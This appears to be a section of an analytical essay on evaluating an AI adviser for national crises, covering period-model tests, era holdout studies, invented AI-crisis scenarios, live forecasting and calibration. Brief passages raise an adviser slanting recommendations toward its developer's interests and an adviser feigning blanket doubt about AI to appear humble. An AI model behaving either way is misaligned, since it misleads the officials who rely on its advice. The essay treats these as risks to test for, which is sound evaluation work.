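None of these models could advise anyone. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The period models also contain some information from after their cutoff dates. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which would spoil a test on the early Cold War. TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library data dated some long-running publications by the year they began.

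The closest thing so far to an era test of reasoning involves programming. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new programs. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is a small but real case of a model handling something its era didn't contain, and larger models did better.

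*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its models, which have fixed training cut-offs, as giving a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. Similarly, it would be impressive if a period model gave good advice on nuclear crises, but a failure would mean little, because these models are weak at almost everything. Even a success would show only that this kind of transfer is possible, since the government would be using a different model.

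### What happened when researchers held out an era

Political scientists have run era tests on much simpler systems. Lagazio and Russett, in *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992*, trained a small network on pairs of countries during the Cold War. The network used eight facts about each pair, such as trade, distance, alliances and how democratic they were, to predict whether a military dispute would begin that year. On Cold War cases it hadn't seen, it correctly classified 82 percent of the disputes and 72 percent of the peaceful years. On cases from the decades before the Cold War, it correctly classified 65 percent of each.

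Lagazio and Russett concluded that much the same forces were at work in both periods. They found that the network scored higher on the earlier one (0.056 against 0.045, after allowing for chance agreement), but this comparison is misleading because the score tends to be higher when the event is less rare. Disputes made up 3.6 percent of the earlier test cases and only 1.2 percent of the Cold War ones. With the same share of disputes in both periods, the Cold War score would have been about 0.12, twice the earlier one. Averaging the two accuracy rates gives a similar result. The network beat guessing by 27 points on the Cold War and by 15 points on the earlier decades, so a little over half of its advantage carried over. The formula can't represent this partial carryover because its t is all-or-nothing.

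Jenke and Gelpi are more pessimistic. In *Theme and Variations* (2017), they used similar tests on statistical models of war across the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They found that the causes of war changed substantially between eras, and warned against applying Cold War findings to other periods.

Good results on a held-out period can also overstate how well a model will predict later events. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a well-known model of political instability that had predicted events from 1995 to 2004 very accurately. The model performed best in those years and relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Likewise, an adviser that passes a test on nuclear-era crises has coped with one change of era, and the next change may be of a different kind.

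### Invented AI crises

Testers can also invent crises that haven't happened. One might begin with reports that a rival is weeks from finishing a powerful AI system. The testers write several versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether inspectors could verify a halt, whether the company would obey an order to stop, or whether a copy of the system exists abroad. Before seeing any answers, a panel of experts records which of these changes should alter the recommendation. The panel then grades advice from people and from the AI adviser without knowing which is which.

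A pass would show that the adviser can work out which facts matter in a situation it has no precedent for, which is the part of t that a backtest covers worst.

The judges have never seen such a crisis either, which is an obvious weakness. A panel of senior officers in 1946 might well have marked Brodie down for dismissing their wartime experience. Disagreement within the panel is useful information, so testers should report it instead of averaging it away.

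The design of the scenario can also decide the result, as the objective seemed to in League and Dawson's border game. They add that war games put a strong pressure to act on players that real life doesn't. Some of the invented crises should therefore be ones in which the best advice is to do nothing. League and Dawson also say that most supposedly scientific games have too few control runs. One run of one scenario, however elaborate, is weak evidence, as it was with Proud Prophet. Payne had each model play both sides of his nuclear crises, and its characteristic behaviour persisted whichever side it played. Testers could do the same to check that an adviser isn't simply following its assigned role.

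### Live records on questions about AI

Officials could have the adviser forecast developments in AI and score its forecasts as the results come in, because it can't have memorised the outcomes of events that haven't happened yet. The survey that Epoch AI analysed could serve as a model. About half of its questions were about tests related to AI research, and the rest covered topics such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, people losing control of AI, company revenue and public opinion.

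A good live record would show that the adviser keeps up with the technology, which superforecasters failed to do in the 2022 tournament, but not that it knows what a president should do about the technology.

Testers need to score the questions about AI separately, because an adviser can have a good average score and still be biased on AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

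Separate scoring leaves fewer questions to base each score on, and even the full contest Wilson reported was too noisy to show whether the professionals or the AI team was better. Entering repeatedly also makes a lucky pass more likely, as with any test a developer reuses. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster makes this objection to a benchmark that tests several AI systems every two weeks.

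### Should recent results count for more?

Live records are also recent, and there is now good evidence that recency matters. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions, on subjects such as patents, medical papers and legal citations. They predicted each model's score in the next period either by averaging all of its earlier scores, which is roughly what an ordinary benchmark does, or by repeating its latest score. Repeating the latest score reduced the average error by about a third with yearly data and a fifth with monthly data. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it reduced the error by 45 percent.

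With yearly data, recent results also helped in choosing between models. Methods that took account of time roughly halved the share of choices that gave up more than two percentage points of accuracy. With monthly data, using each model's latest score as the forecast predicted performance better but didn't improve the choice of model. Much of the error it removed was common to all the models, so their ranking stayed the same.

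This suggests reporting an adviser's scores by period. If it was right in 27 of 30 crises before 1990 and 6 of 10 since 2010, its pooled score is 82.5 percent, but 60 percent is probably the better guide to next year. The recent score is imprecise, though, because 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Setting old results aside is harder for a government with forty crises than it was for Thomas and colleagues, who had thousands of examples in even their smallest dataset.

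Thomas and colleagues also found that methods which modelled the trend in monthly scores predicted later scores better than repeating the latest one. They were predicting the scores of unchanged models from at least a year of monthly results. Madaan and colleagues, who failed to project change forwards, adjusted the models themselves, so the two findings need not conflict.

In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained small models on web text from single years. The models performed better on text from years close to their training year than on text from distant ones, and worse on text from after that year than on text from before it. This is a reason for caution about the dispute network, which Lagazio and Russett trained on a later period and tested on an earlier one. A government needs an adviser trained on past crises to work on later ones, which may be harder.

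All of this evidence concerns gradual change. Recent scores predicted performance a month and a year later well because conditions stayed mostly the same, which might not be true in a crisis involving advanced AI.

### Small incidents involving real AI

Ord and colleagues suggest checking estimates of rare disasters against smaller, more common ones. Minor AI incidents already happen often enough for this. When OpenAI paused its training in September 2026, for example, officials could have told an adviser what they knew on the first day and asked how long the pause would last, whether competitors would follow, and what the government should offer or demand. They could have sealed the answers and scored them later.

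Passing a test on real AI incidents would show that the adviser can deal with real companies, incomplete briefings and current technology. Officials could also check whether the adviser's own interests affect its advice by comparing what it recommends for incidents at its developer with what it recommends for similar incidents at other companies.

However, most small incidents stay small. If 19 out of 20 do, an adviser that always predicts this is right 95 percent of the time but useless in the one that escalates. Testers should compare every adviser's score with the score this constant prediction would get. A small incident also lacks much of what makes a crisis dangerous, since no leader involved fears a war or has to decide within the hour whether to start one. Good advice about a paused training run is therefore better evidence of the adviser's knowledge of the industry than of its judgement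 under threat.

### Does the adviser know when it is out of its depth?

An adviser that is often wrong in new situations is much less dangerous if it indicates when it is likely to be wrong. To test this, officials can mix familiar crises with strange ones and ask the adviser for a recommendation on each, along with the probability that the recommendation is right. If it succeeds in 85 percent of the familiar cases and 45 percent of the strange ones, its average stated confidence should be about 40 points lower on the strange ones. If the adviser passes, a leader could use a different t for each crisis, based on the adviser's stated confidence. The weather models trained without severe cyclones gave no indication that their forecasts of such storms were unreliable.

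A language model's prediction errors can indicate that an event is unfamiliar to it. Levine and colleagues measured how badly Talkie predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its errors rose after the 1930 cut-off, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in three period models, while a modern model's errors stayed about level across the centuries. But Talkie's errors levelled off after the 1960s, so they didn't distinguish events thirty years past the cut-off from events seventy years past it.

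A model can assign a low probability to the text describing an event and still answer questions about the future as if little would change. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

The measure also doesn't separate unfamiliar wording from unfamiliar events. Luo and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 everyday questions in the style of the 1800s, keeping the difficulty the same. Accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent for a modern model and rose from 36 to 40 percent for TypewriterLM. In *Chronologic*, some modern models did worse than chance when scored on which answer they assigned the highest probability, because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers than to authentic ones.

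Testers should vary the wording and the substance of a crisis separately. They could retell the Cuban missile crisis in terms of data centres and software while keeping the underlying problem the same, and the adviser's confidence should stay about the same. They could also write a crisis that reads like 1962 but in which delay would be disastrous, and the adviser's confidence should fall. The second test matters more, because an adviser that misses the difference will be confident in bad advice. An adviser could also learn to express doubt whenever a briefing mentions AI, which would look like humility in most tests but be of no use to a leader.

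### Reliance, a hearing or neither

One reasonable policy is for the leader to rely on the adviser in familiar crises but, in new ones, to consider its argument without giving it extra weight because of its record. If t is 0.95 in a familiar crisis and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of good advice is about 88 percent, compared with 55 percent in the new crisis.

Human advisers face the same novelty, which is a reason not to go further and ignore the AI adviser altogether. Suppose a human adviser would have been right in 70 percent of past crises, has a 50 percent chance that this experience transfers (t = 0.5), and would be right 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. The chance of good advice is again 55 percent. These figures are invented, and a government can't easily replace them with real ones, because experienced advisers already know how past crises such as the Cuban missile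 crisis ended. But anyone who rejects the AI adviser because its record might not transfer has to explain why a human adviser's experience would.

A leader also can't avoid the problem by waiting for better estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI and risk assessment, argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. A president who ignores the adviser still risks relying on worse advice.

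The value of hearing from both the human and the AI adviser depends on how well the leader can tell which one is right. If each is right 55 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right about 80 percent of the time. A leader who could always identify the right adviser would therefore choose correctly about 80 percent of the time, while one who picked at random when they disagreed would still be right only 55 percent of the time. The gain also shrinks if the human has been reading the AI's drafts, because their errors will then overlap.

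How sure a leader needs to be also depends on the stakes of the recommendation. If a wrong decision to strike would do ten times as much harm as a right one would do good, a leader should be more than 91 percent sure before ordering it. The adviser falls short of that even in the familiar crisis. Opening a private channel to the rival might do only as much harm if wrong as good if right, in which case being more than 50 percent sure is enough. A leader could reasonably accept the adviser's suggestion to open the channel and reject its suggestion to attack, even though the adviser's record and the doubts about transfer are the same for both.
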